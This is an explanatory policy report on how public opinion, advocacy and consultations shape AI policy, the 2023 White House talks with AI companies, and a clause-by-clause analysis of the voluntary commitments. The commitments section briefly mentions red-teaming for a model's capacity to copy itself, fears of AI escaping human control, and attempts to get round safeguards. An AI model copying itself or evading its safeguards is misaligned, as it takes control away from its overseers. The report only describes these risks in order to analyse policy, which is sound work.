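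Events could also drive both, as in the drone example. If enthusiasts tweet about a new AI system on the day of its release and congressional offices do so a week later, the public's tweets will predict those of Congress even if no member has read them. Schiff's models include the newspaper's coverage, which should reflect some events, but they leave out elections and sudden crises. He warns against reading the results as proof of cause. Senninger and Seeberg (2024), in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, list four kinds of information that earlier research suggests may move politicians: public concern, news stories, attention from rival parties and statistics about the problem. Schiff's models cover only the first two.

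All the data also predate ChatGPT. Since its release, AI has become far more familiar, and legislators hear about it from many more sources. The public's influence could have grown because more voters care about AI, or shrunk because companies and campaigners now compete harder for legislators' attention.

### Which part of the public Congress follows

An earlier and broader study seems to contradict Schiff's. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, examined tweets on 46 political issues during the Congress of 2013–14, from the minimum wage to the war in Syria. They also used vector autoregression, but with daily data and a seven-day memory. Their main advance was to divide the public into groups:

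- About 25,000 randomly chosen American users stood for the general public.
- Another 10,000 users, each of whom followed at least one of five large news outlets, stood for the attentive public.
- Two further groups of 10,000 followed three or more members of Congress from one party and none from the other, and the researchers treated them as party supporters.

Members of Congress followed the public more than they led it, and they followed their own party's supporters most closely. When a party's supporters raised the share of their attention on an issue by 10 percentage points for one day, its members in Congress gave the issue about 3 points more over the next 15 days. After the same change among the attentive public, Democrats gave the issue about 2.25 points more and Republicans about 1.75. For the general public, the responses were 2 and 1.5 points, respectively. The researchers concluded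 that legislators respond mainly to their supporters, with little evidence that they respond to the public at large.

Schiff presents his finding as contradicting this one, but the two are easier to reconcile than that suggests. The general public in *Who Leads?* was a random sample of users, most of whom seldom discussed politics. Schiff studied people who had chosen to tweet about AI, so they were more like the attentive group, which did lead Congress. The estimates for the general public in *Who Leads?* are also not negligible, though they are smaller than the others. Barberá and colleagues discount them partly because people who pay little attention to politics rarely shift a tenth of their attention to a single issue.

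Both studies are therefore consistent with legislators noticing people who are already engaged with a subject. They also share some weaknesses. Barberá and colleagues describe their results as descriptive rather than causal, and a tweet takes a member of Congress very little effort and commits them to nothing.

Members of Congress followed their own supporters most closely on the issues those supporters discussed most. If that pattern holds for AI today, a Republican member would have more reason to act when alarm about AI spreads among committed Republicans than when it rises by the same amount in the country as a whole.

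### Organised advocacy

Organisations can bring an issue to a legislator without waiting for the public to raise it. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested how well this works with a randomised field experiment. In late 2021, they and a nonpartisan think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislators' offices, nearly all of those in the country.

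Each office was randomly sent one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. Some emails also stressed technological competition, while others stressed ethics. All invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December.

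Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. The difference is too small to show that stories work better. It is still surprising that a short account of one man's arrest did as well as a fact sheet, since governments in this field set up task forces and fellowships to acquire expertise.

Engagement here meant clicking a link to further material, or registering for or attending the webinar. The researchers did not measure whether a legislator changed her mind, sponsored a bill or voted differently, and the person who clicked may often have been an assistant. The percentages are also relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would mean 13 or 14 in 100. A link to a story or fact sheet may also simply be more tempting than one to an organisation's home page.

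Within those limits, the evidence is stronger than any from Twitter. The emails were assigned at random, so a passing news event can't explain the difference between the groups. Schiff and Schiff show that what an advocate sends can cause a legislator's office to pay attention. But the sender was a think tank, and the emails included no petition or poll. The experiment therefore shows how outside groups can get an office's attention, whether or not the public agrees with them.

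Ethical messages did as well as economic ones, and Schiff and Schiff add in a summary for a general audience that this held regardless of party. The result is somewhat at odds with the claim that Congress listens to the public only on the economic side of AI. State legislators in 2021 may have differed from members of Congress in 2017–2019. It's also easier to click on a story about a wrongful arrest than to take a public position on one, let alone write a rule to prevent another. The federal documents from 2016 to 2020 similarly mentioned ethics often but contained few proposals. Advocates who want ethical rules may already have sympathetic listeners but lack workable proposals.

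Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI. The legislatures with the fewest resources, which presumably need outside information most, were the hardest to reach this way.

The largest companies have better forms of advocacy than mass emails. Research that Signé summarises describes big technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to act in all of Kingdon's streams at once. They draw attention to some problems rather than others, offer their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. Politicians also invite them to testify. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft among the witnesses at a series of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Critics such as Margaret Mitchell, a former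 Google researcher, testified too, but many of the witnesses came from the industry that the senators were considering regulating.

### Public consultations

Governments also ask for comments directly, and anyone may answer. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three such consultations on AI. Australia asked about responsible AI in general. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about AI models with openly available weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Colombia asked about a national roadmap for adopting AI ethically.

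| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | June 1–Aug. 4, 2023 | Feb. 20–Mar. 27, 2024 | Jan. 29–Feb. 6, 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Firms and business groups | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Universities and research bodies | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Nonprofits and civil society | 14% | 5% | 4% |

The Australian percentages are based on the 447 submissions the government published. People gave their sector on Colombia's form, so some of those in the academic row were probably writing for themselves.

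Only a tiny fraction of each country's population responded, and the governments did little to reach more people. The NTIA announced its consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Its notice contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia gave people just over a week to respond. Its ministry left the draft roadmap out of the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find.

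Australia tried harder to involve the public, with a two-month consultation, a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of roundtables. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on the Robodebt scandal, which gave the public more reason to take an interest. Robodebt was an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded repayments from people on welfare.

Officials' use of the comments varied even more. Australia published an interim response in January 2024 that summarised the comments and linked people's concerns to planned measures, including a temporary group of experts to design safeguards. The response covered points from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual. In the United States, the head of the NTIA said the agency had listened to concerns, but its report didn't show how the comments had affected its conclusions. Colombia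 published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed and used the comments, but the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That is hard to dispute for Colombia, where six days left little time to reconsider anything. It looks too harsh for Australia, because their own account traces a new advisory body to requests in the submissions. The American case is uncertain, because an agency can be swayed by comments without documenting it. They also emphasize the low turnout, but a few hundred submissions could contain every important argument. However, nobody can infer from them how many citizens hold each view, especially since people with a professional interest are much more likely to know that the consultation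 exists.

### When thousands of people answer

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and the think tank IFP counted 10,068 submissions. Only about 755 came from companies, nonprofits, governments, professional associations and academics, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Nearly all the rest came from private individuals.

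The White House (2025) called this evidence of Americans' deep interest in AI. However, when it listed the parties whose views it had sought, it named academia, industry groups, private companies and state, local and tribal governments, but not ordinary citizens. When IAPP compared the comments with the finished plan, it also focused on comments from organisations.

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that companies commenting on the plan broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation, while civil society groups stressed risk, trust and accountability. Two of the executive orders connected with the plan, one to speed up permits for data centres and another to promote exports of American AI, are closer to what the companies wanted. But the president had asked for the plan in an order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in AI", so the administration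 had chosen its direction before it read the comments.

Individuals also write differently from organisations. *DOCKET* (2026) examines comments on proposed US federal rules in general, not only those on AI. Industry devoted 63% of its comments to economic matters, and law firms devoted 67% of theirs to legal matters. Individuals sent the most comments but spread them over every kind of concern. Officials who must answer legal and economic objections will find them well organised in submissions by paid professionals. Some legal scholars call this information capture, meaning that well-resourced groups influence a rule by supplying material that officials must address. But individuals' comments are not always vague, and nearly one in ten of those in *DOCKET* was technical.

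Companies don't always use this advantage. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence cited in comments on AI, found that industry cited less of every type of evidence than any other group except individuals, and relied mostly on websites. Business commenters were also the most likely to cite their own research. The study attributes the risk of capture to a few organisations that repeatedly submit their own findings, rather than to industry as a whole.

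A California working group on AI policy published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and explained in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) how it had used them. It had asked mainly for experts' views, and most responses came from academia, business and nonprofit groups. The group handled the comments better than the NTIA did, but it heard from even fewer people.

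### Attempts to widen the input

Aaronson and Moreno recommend advertising consultations through people the public trusts, holding regular online town halls, and giving citizens plain background material, such as short videos. In 2025 the government of Washington, D.C. used Deliberation.io, an online platform with AI tools, to support public discussion. Researchers have also built an AI system, the Habermas Machine, that drafts a common statement from people's differing opinions. Participants often preferred its drafts to those of human mediators.

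Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, let an AI agent take a citizen's place in policy discussions. The agent interviews the person about a policy question, then argues for their views in a discussion with other agents, while another AI system drafts the result. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, hope this could let people take part in far more decisions than they have time for, including highly technical ones.

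In a test with 746 American adults, each person helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion with AI agents, by sending an agent to speak for them, and by giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. On a 10-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system.

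According to Anthis and colleagues, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. When they compared all three processes at the end, the figure was a little under 60%. People who disliked having an agent complained of losing control, and one said, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

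That complaint points to a serious weakness. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, the researchers varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the group's budget came to what each represented person wanted. People got more of what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Speaking later also helped, and some companies' models were more persuasive than others. A citizen who knew which instructions worked, or could afford a better model, would have more influence than a neighbour with the same opinion. Today's consultations already favour people who know how to write a submission, and agents could reproduce that advantage.

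The agents could also be too agreeable. When the researchers first asked them to write a policy in ordinary prose, the agents agreed as early as possible in every discussion. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces a choice between priorities.

The experiment differed greatly from a real consultation. Each participant was the only human in the discussion, and the agents represented invented people. Participants split evenly when asked to compare discussion with agents to discussion among humans, which they had not tried. No official had agreed to act on the budgets, and many people doubt that officials would. Across the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation, according to figures that Aaronson and Moreno cite.

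## How the alarm of early 2023 led to negotiations at the White House

White House officials called in the heads of four AI companies on May 4, 2023, worked on a set of commitments with the industry and announced them on July 21. During those eleven weeks, officials also met with scientists, union leaders and civil rights groups, but only the companies had to agree to the wording. The White House never asked the public to comment on the commitments.

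### From ChatGPT to the first meeting

In October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, President Biden's staff published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding statement of principles, and the administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Neither step imposed any duty on the companies building chatbots.

ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) describes how Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show the president the technology. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on March 14. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Elon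 Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed the letter, but none of the leading companies paused.

In a YouGov poll at the start of April, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Biden, who met his council of science advisers on April 4, was more guarded. When asked whether AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products*).

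His staff were already talking to the companies. In April, Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other firms to discuss cybersecurity. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, she also urged them to consider watermarks, hidden or visible signs that AI has produced a picture or recording. The promises the companies made three months later included watermarking.

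On May 1, *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. The White House meeting took place three days later. Hinton's departure added to the alarm, but officials had probably arranged the meeting before they heard of it.

The White House (2023) listed ten senior officials at the meeting, led by Vice President Kamala Harris, and four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden dropped in. The group discussed how open companies should be about their systems, and how to test those systems and protect them from attackers. The executives agreed only to keep talking. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) mentioned possible new regulations and legislation,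 and said she looked forward to "the follow through and follow up in the weeks to come".

### Alarm during the talks

On May 16 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee and proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (Keegan, 2023) counts him among executives who "practically begged for regulation". Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman and Amodei, whose companies were then negotiating with the White House.

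In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken between May 9 and 15, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten the future of humanity. The poll, the hearing and the extinction statement all came after the May 4 meeting, so they can't have started the process, though they may have kept up the pressure for an agreement.

Biden also met AI experts and civil society advocates in San Francisco on June 20. He told the advocates, "Take as long as you need," according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). In July Harris met leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups.

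### What the two sides wanted

Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI that June, briefly described the negotiations in Washington AI Network's *White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024). He said the president and vice president raised the need for voluntary commitments with the chief executives in May, officials then worked on them with the companies, and the companies returned with promises in July. The chief of staff's office seems to have been central to this work. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Former president Barack Obama also helped prepare for the companies to sign, according to aides quoted in an NBC News report relayed by TheBlaze.

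Nobody involved has said much about the disagreements. In August 2023 a reporter asked Prabhakar which commitments had been hardest to get. She named none, but said the market was "a constraint on how far these individual companies can go" (Fortune, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, 2023).

A company that spends months on testing can lose customers to a rival that skips it. That risk is smaller if all the leading companies promise to run the same tests, and the White House could bring them together without a law. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection, called the industry "supercompetitive" in an interview carried by Claims Journal (2023) and said the companies would not have come together under other circumstances.

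The companies disagreed about regulation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licences for highly capable models, as Altman did. Many others in the industry preferred to regulate themselves. IAPP's *Spilling the tea on AI accountability*, an analysis of comments to the Commerce Department, found participants arguing that government standards would quickly go out of date. Both groups could accept voluntary promises, since these imposed no standards and didn't rule out licences later.

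After the May meeting, the companies asked the White House for another one about cybersecurity threats, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Civil society groups also had some influence, and Buchanan credits them with the idea that companies should publish reports on their systems' abilities and limits.

### What was missing in July

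Without the drafts, nobody outside the talks can say which clauses the companies struck out, but the final promises can be compared with the concerns officials described before the May meeting. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), held on May 3, a senior official listed risks to safety and security, civil rights, privacy, trust in democracy, and jobs. By July the companies had promised something on the first four, though on privacy they mainly promised research. They had promised nothing to limit job losses. Biden said only that the companies would invest in education and new jobs.

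The pledge also left out copyright, although the official had called intellectual property one of the many issues under discussion. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no promise to pay creators or to disclose what data the companies used for training. The pledge set no benchmarks for judging compliance, and the White House couldn't give a timetable for checking it.

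The promises also covered less than officials had seemed to want in May, when they insisted that companies make sure their products were safe before release. The July text applied mostly to models more powerful than any then available, so the chatbots that had caused the alarm were largely exempt.

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said companies would almost certainly not volunteer for measures that affected their business models. The omissions fit her view, since paying for training data could have cost the companies a great deal. But Suleyman thought it significant that companies would let testers try to break their models and then share the methods with competitors. A White House official told reporters that the commitments would change what companies were doing in some cases.

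### Why the administration settled for promises

The White House negotiated with companies partly because it wanted to act quickly. Biden thought the government had reacted too late to social media, and a promise could take effect as soon as a company made it. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) described the commitments as an immediate step before a longer push for legislation.

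The administration also lacked some of the powers it needed. Buchanan said it could not require watermarks or force companies to publish information about their training data. Only Congress could change that, and in 2023 Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. Members had introduced several narrower AI bills, but a comprehensive law was far off. Fortune (2023) reported that the Senate held nine forums with 165 guests between September and December. When they ended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, still called a comprehensive bipartisan law "exceedingly ambitious".

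However, the lack of legal power only partly explains the choice. Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make leading developers give the government their safety test results. If that was lawful, the government could presumably have done it in July. Officials may have needed the extra months to draft the order, or they may have wanted to try cooperation first.

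Buchanan's later remarks suggest that the administration also preferred a mild approach. In December 2024, he said in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that it had deliberately taken "a light touch on AI". He compared AI with the railways, where he said safety standards had reduced accidents and also allowed trains to go faster. The administration might therefore have begun with promises even if it had had full legal powers.

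Officials presented the commitments as a first step. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". Axios warned that legislators might treat the commitments as a reason to delay stricter bills. A White House official replied that legislation was still needed.

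### Whether public worry caused the commitments

Public concern about AI rose sharply between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, and the White House negotiated during those months. The timing is consistent with alarm having led to the negotiations, but Pew didn't measure concern in between, so its figures can't show how much of the rise came before the May meeting.

Some journalists saw a political motive. The Washington Times (2023) wrote that the administration wished "to be seen taking action on AI danger" as fears grew. The May 4 guest list gives this some support, because it included Mike Donilon, Biden's longtime political strategist. But he was one of ten officials, and others dealt with national security, the economy and science. Labour and civil rights groups, both important allies of the Democrats, also pressed the White House to address harms to workers and minorities.

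Biden gave his own reasons on July 21, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He spoke of the harm done by social media, threats to democracy and national security, and the companies' duty to earn people's trust. He also said Americans were seeing that AI could disrupt jobs. Neither Biden nor the official on the May press call mentioned a poll. That is weak evidence against public influence, since politicians seldom admit to following polls.

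The content of the promises is stronger evidence that calming voters was not the White House's main aim. Job loss is the fear about AI that people most often report to pollsters, yet the companies promised nothing to prevent it. If calming voters had been the main aim, the White House would probably have pushed hard for something on jobs, though the companies could have refused. The promise on watermarks did address fakes and scams, which also worry voters. But Bruce Reed, Zients's deputy, said Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and had heard of software that could copy a voice from three seconds of sound, and the Associated Press report traces Biden's interest in labelling to such fakes. Reed also recalled Biden watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, but it opened only nine days before the announcement, too late to have had much effect on the talks.

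Expert warnings probably influenced Biden. He consulted scientists repeatedly, and the pause letter appeared six weeks before the chief executives came to the White House. Yet he never called for a pause. He asked for testing and disclosure, which would let development continue.

Some experts were also working inside the government before the public took much notice of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that the White House recruited Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre. The centre got nearly all its money from a foundation whose main donors included Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, argued in 2024 that such arrangements let AI companies influence policy from the inside. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only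 to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper's main example is the restriction on chip exports. It offers no evidence that Anthropic or its investors used this connection to shape the 2023 commitments.

The companies' interests better explain why they signed than why the White House asked them to. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* says that growing calls for regulation gave them "ample incentive to accept voluntary limits" while they tried to influence later laws. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told Michigan Public in *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that large companies, because they are already established, like such agreements. But by Buchanan's account, Biden and Harris started the talks, and no participant has contradicted this. The companies' influence is easier to see in what they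 left out of the final text.

**Competition with the European Union** may have played a smaller part. The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on June 14, while the White House talks were under way. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, noted that the EU would soon require by law much of what the White House was seeking through promises. The official on the May press call denied that there was a race, but this is weak evidence because an official would probably have denied it either way. The White House consulted 20 other governments about the commitments, including France, Germany and Italy, and Meta's Nick Clegg called them a model for other governments. Both facts suggest that Washington and the companies wanted to influence rules abroad. But the EU had been working on its law since 2021, so its plans don't explain why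 the White House acted in the spring of 2023.

National security is a better-supported explanation for the negotiations. Neuberger's April meeting was about cybersecurity, the national security adviser attended the May meeting, and the July promises covered tests for biological and cyber risks and the protection of model weights. Buchanan later explained that the government needed the companies' cooperation because they had developed the new AI systems privately and it had very little control over what they released. The Defense Department had paid for earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons and radar, which helped officials understand and shape them.

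The best-supported explanation is that ChatGPT alarmed the public and the White House at about the same time. Officials then acted on their own concerns, chiefly about security and repeating the mistakes made with social media, and public worry probably gave them another reason to hurry. The strength of that reason is hard to judge without internal polling, early drafts and the administration's correspondence with the companies. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin requesting Biden's White House records in January 2030.

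## What the companies promised in 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, released on July 21, 2023, sets out the companies' commitments in about three pages. It groups eight promises under safety, security and trust, and its introduction calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. A White House fact sheet from the same day restated the promises in plainer words, some of which went further than what the companies had agreed to.

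Seven companies signed that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On September 12 the White House (2023) announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined last, on July 26, 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

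The first seven companies to sign included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to build the most capable models, Tim Fist wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of comments by researchers at a security think tank. The later signers were more mixed and included Nvidia, which mainly designs chips, and Salesforce, which mainly sells business software. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that all sixteen made essentially the same promises. Some had therefore promised to guard the weights of advanced models even though they developed hardly any.

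### Safety

The first commitment is to red-teaming. Companies promised to test every major new release within the commitments' scope, partly with independent experts, and to pay "significant attention" to five subjects:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting software flaws
- the use of tools, including control of physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself
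- bias and discrimination

The tests for help with weapons and software flaws address people's misuse of AI, which worries more Americans than AI agents acting on their own. Among the commitments, the tests for self-copying come closest to addressing the fear that AI could escape human control.

Companies can decide how hard to test their models. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* notes that the promise specifies no common tests or benchmarks. Ee and O’Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* identifies a more serious gap, which is that nothing connects the test results to the decision to release a model. A company could discover that its model helps people make a pathogen, release the model anyway and still have kept this promise. The fact sheet described testing "before their release", but the commitment doesn't specify when the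 tests must happen.

The second commitment is to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards. It addresses the same fears as red-teaming, since a company that finds a danger could warn the rest. But the only firm duty is to set up or join a forum that develops shared standards. The forum "can" help members exchange information, but no company has to report any particular finding. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a body, the Frontier Model Forum. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's support might ease other researchers' concerns that antitrust law could limit such cooperation.

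### Security

The third commitment is to protect the weights of unreleased models, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's supervision. Companies promised to store the weights securely, limit access to staff who need it for their jobs, and set up a programme for detecting insider threats. This commitment addresses the worry that criminals or hostile governments will obtain powerful AI.

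The promise to protect model weights required little that was against the companies' interests. Fist noted that training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, which already gave companies a financial reason to guard the weights. The insider-threat programme only had to match the protection a company gave its other most valuable secrets, so a company that guarded those secrets poorly could keep the promise without improving its security.

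The commitment covers theft and leaks but not a company's decision to publish weights for anyone to download. According to the fact sheet, the companies agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered", but the full text contains no such promise. Paul Scharre of CNAS called even the fact sheet's wording "a gaping hole". Meta had released its Llama 2 model that week, and a version without safeguards appeared online within a day. The companies may have promised nothing more definite because Meta favoured open release and most of the other signers were warier of it.

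The fourth commitment is to reward outsiders who report flaws. Companies can offer bounties or prizes, or add their AI systems to an existing programme that pays people for finding software bugs. This gives outsiders a small part in the independent checking of AI that much of the public wants. But the companies set no minimum reward and no time limit for fixing a flaw. They also did not rule out suing researchers who probe their systems. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that fear of legal action discourages such work. If a model's weights are public, a badly handled report could also alert attackers to a flaw that many copies still have, because each user would have to repair their own copy.

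### Trust

The fifth commitment is to mark AI-generated sound and images with watermarks or with provenance data, which record where a file came from. The companies also promised tools for checking whether their own systems had made a particular file. Of all the commitments, this one responds most directly to public worry about faked pictures and cloned voices.

The watermarking promise doesn't cover text, so a fraudulent email written by a chatbot would carry no mark. Caleb Withers of CNAS called this a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the time mainly produced text. He added, though, that people can usually defeat watermarks by editing the material. The promise also exempts content that is easy to tell from reality, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. It applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing a watermark, and it sets no deadline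 for developing one.

Under the sixth commitment, a company must publish a report on each significant new public release within scope. The report must cover the model's limitations, its safety evaluations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. These reports could help people who distrust AI companies judge their products. But companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish, and they decide which findings those are. WilmerHale found no requirement on how detailed the reports must be. The commitment also doesn't require a company to report on a powerful model it uses only internally.

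The seventh commitment is to "prioritize" research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy. Companies also "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, protecting children and managing AI's risks. These commitments mention several common worries but require almost nothing specific. For example, Wang and colleagues write that protecting children could mean preventing a model from generating abusive images or monitoring how young children use chatbots.

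The eighth commitment is to develop and deploy advanced AI to help with problems such as climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats. It promotes AI's benefits but does little to address fears about the technology, apart from cyberattacks. The companies also promised to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand AI, but did not say how much money or effort they would commit.

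### Worries that no commitment answers

The training promise is the only part of the text about employment. A company could automate thousands of its own or its customers' jobs without breaking any commitment. No company promised to warn workers, retrain the people it displaced or report how many jobs its products had replaced.

The companies did not promise to slow down either. Most Americans had supported a pause in YouGov's April poll, but in July the companies promised to build more advanced models. Their commitments do not specifically address people becoming dependent on AI or students failing to learn, and they include no compensation for people harmed by a model.

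### Which models the promises cover

A scope clause limits the commitments further. In July, promises that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The models to surpass included GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, instead compares a new model with the same company's most advanced existing model.

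Suppose everyone agreed on a single score for a model's overall power, and GPT-4 led the industry with 100 points. Three new models would then fare as follows:

| New model | Its score | Its maker's previous best | July clause | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller company's improved model | 80 | 60 | Not covered | Covered |
| The leader's cheaper, lighter model | 90 | 100 | Not covered | Not covered |
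| The leader's new flagship | 110 | 100 | Covered | Covered |

Under the July clause, the smaller company could release its model without red-teaming or a public report, because GPT-4 was already stronger. The September clause covers that model, which makes sense if the company has less experience of testing than OpenAI or if its model is dangerous in some way that GPT-4 is not.

The September clause can also be narrower, however. It refers to the best model a company has "produced", while the July clause refers to models already released. If the leading company has a 130-point model in its laboratory and releases a 110-point one, the July clause covers the release, but a literal reading of the September clause does not.

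The word "current" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the day a company signed or the day it releases a new model. Suppose a company that signed in July 2023 releases a model in 2025 that scores 120 points, when a rival already sells one that scores 150. The new model is covered if it is compared with GPT-4, but not if it is compared with the rival's model. There is also no agreed way to score models, so companies could disagree about which of two is more powerful "overall". Fist thought the commitments would probably not cover narrower systems even if they were dangerous, such as a model that was excellent at chemistry and poor at everything else.

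The clause affects five of the eight promises: red-teaming, securing model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, marking AI-generated content and public reporting. The other three don't refer to models within scope. They are also among the vaguest, so the clause mainly limits the promises with the most specific duties.

The September text changed the scope and loosened some duties. It recognised that companies' responsibilities depend on their roles, and it required them to give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It also made red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy laws and contracts, which could let a company cite a confidentiality agreement as a reason not to share a finding. The document names no signers and doesn't state whether the new wording replaced the old for the first seven companies.

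### How long the promises last

The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so the promises were temporary but had no fixed end date. The White House kept this wording in September.

The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count. A company could argue that the EU's AI Act had released it from a promise, and a critic could reply that a promise to the American government should last until there is an American law. It is also unclear whether the commitments end together or one at a time. If Congress passed a law on watermarks alone, the promise to mark images might lapse while the promise to protect model weights continued.

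Wang and colleagues note that the commitments did not end when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. But companies' public support for them became less clear. Early that year Anthropic removed several of the promises from its website, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project (OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour them (People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025)). Outsiders had to rely on Clark's word because the commitments include no procedure for withdrawing and don't require a company to announce that it has withdrawn.

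### No deadlines, measures, monitor or penalties

The White House said the companies were making the promises immediately, but the text sets no deadlines. It doesn't define how much testing or security is enough, and it puts nobody in charge of checking. A company that breaks a promise faces no fine, and the text doesn't provide for removing it from the list of signers. The 2026 accord added independent audits but, as Duball reports, no means of enforcement.

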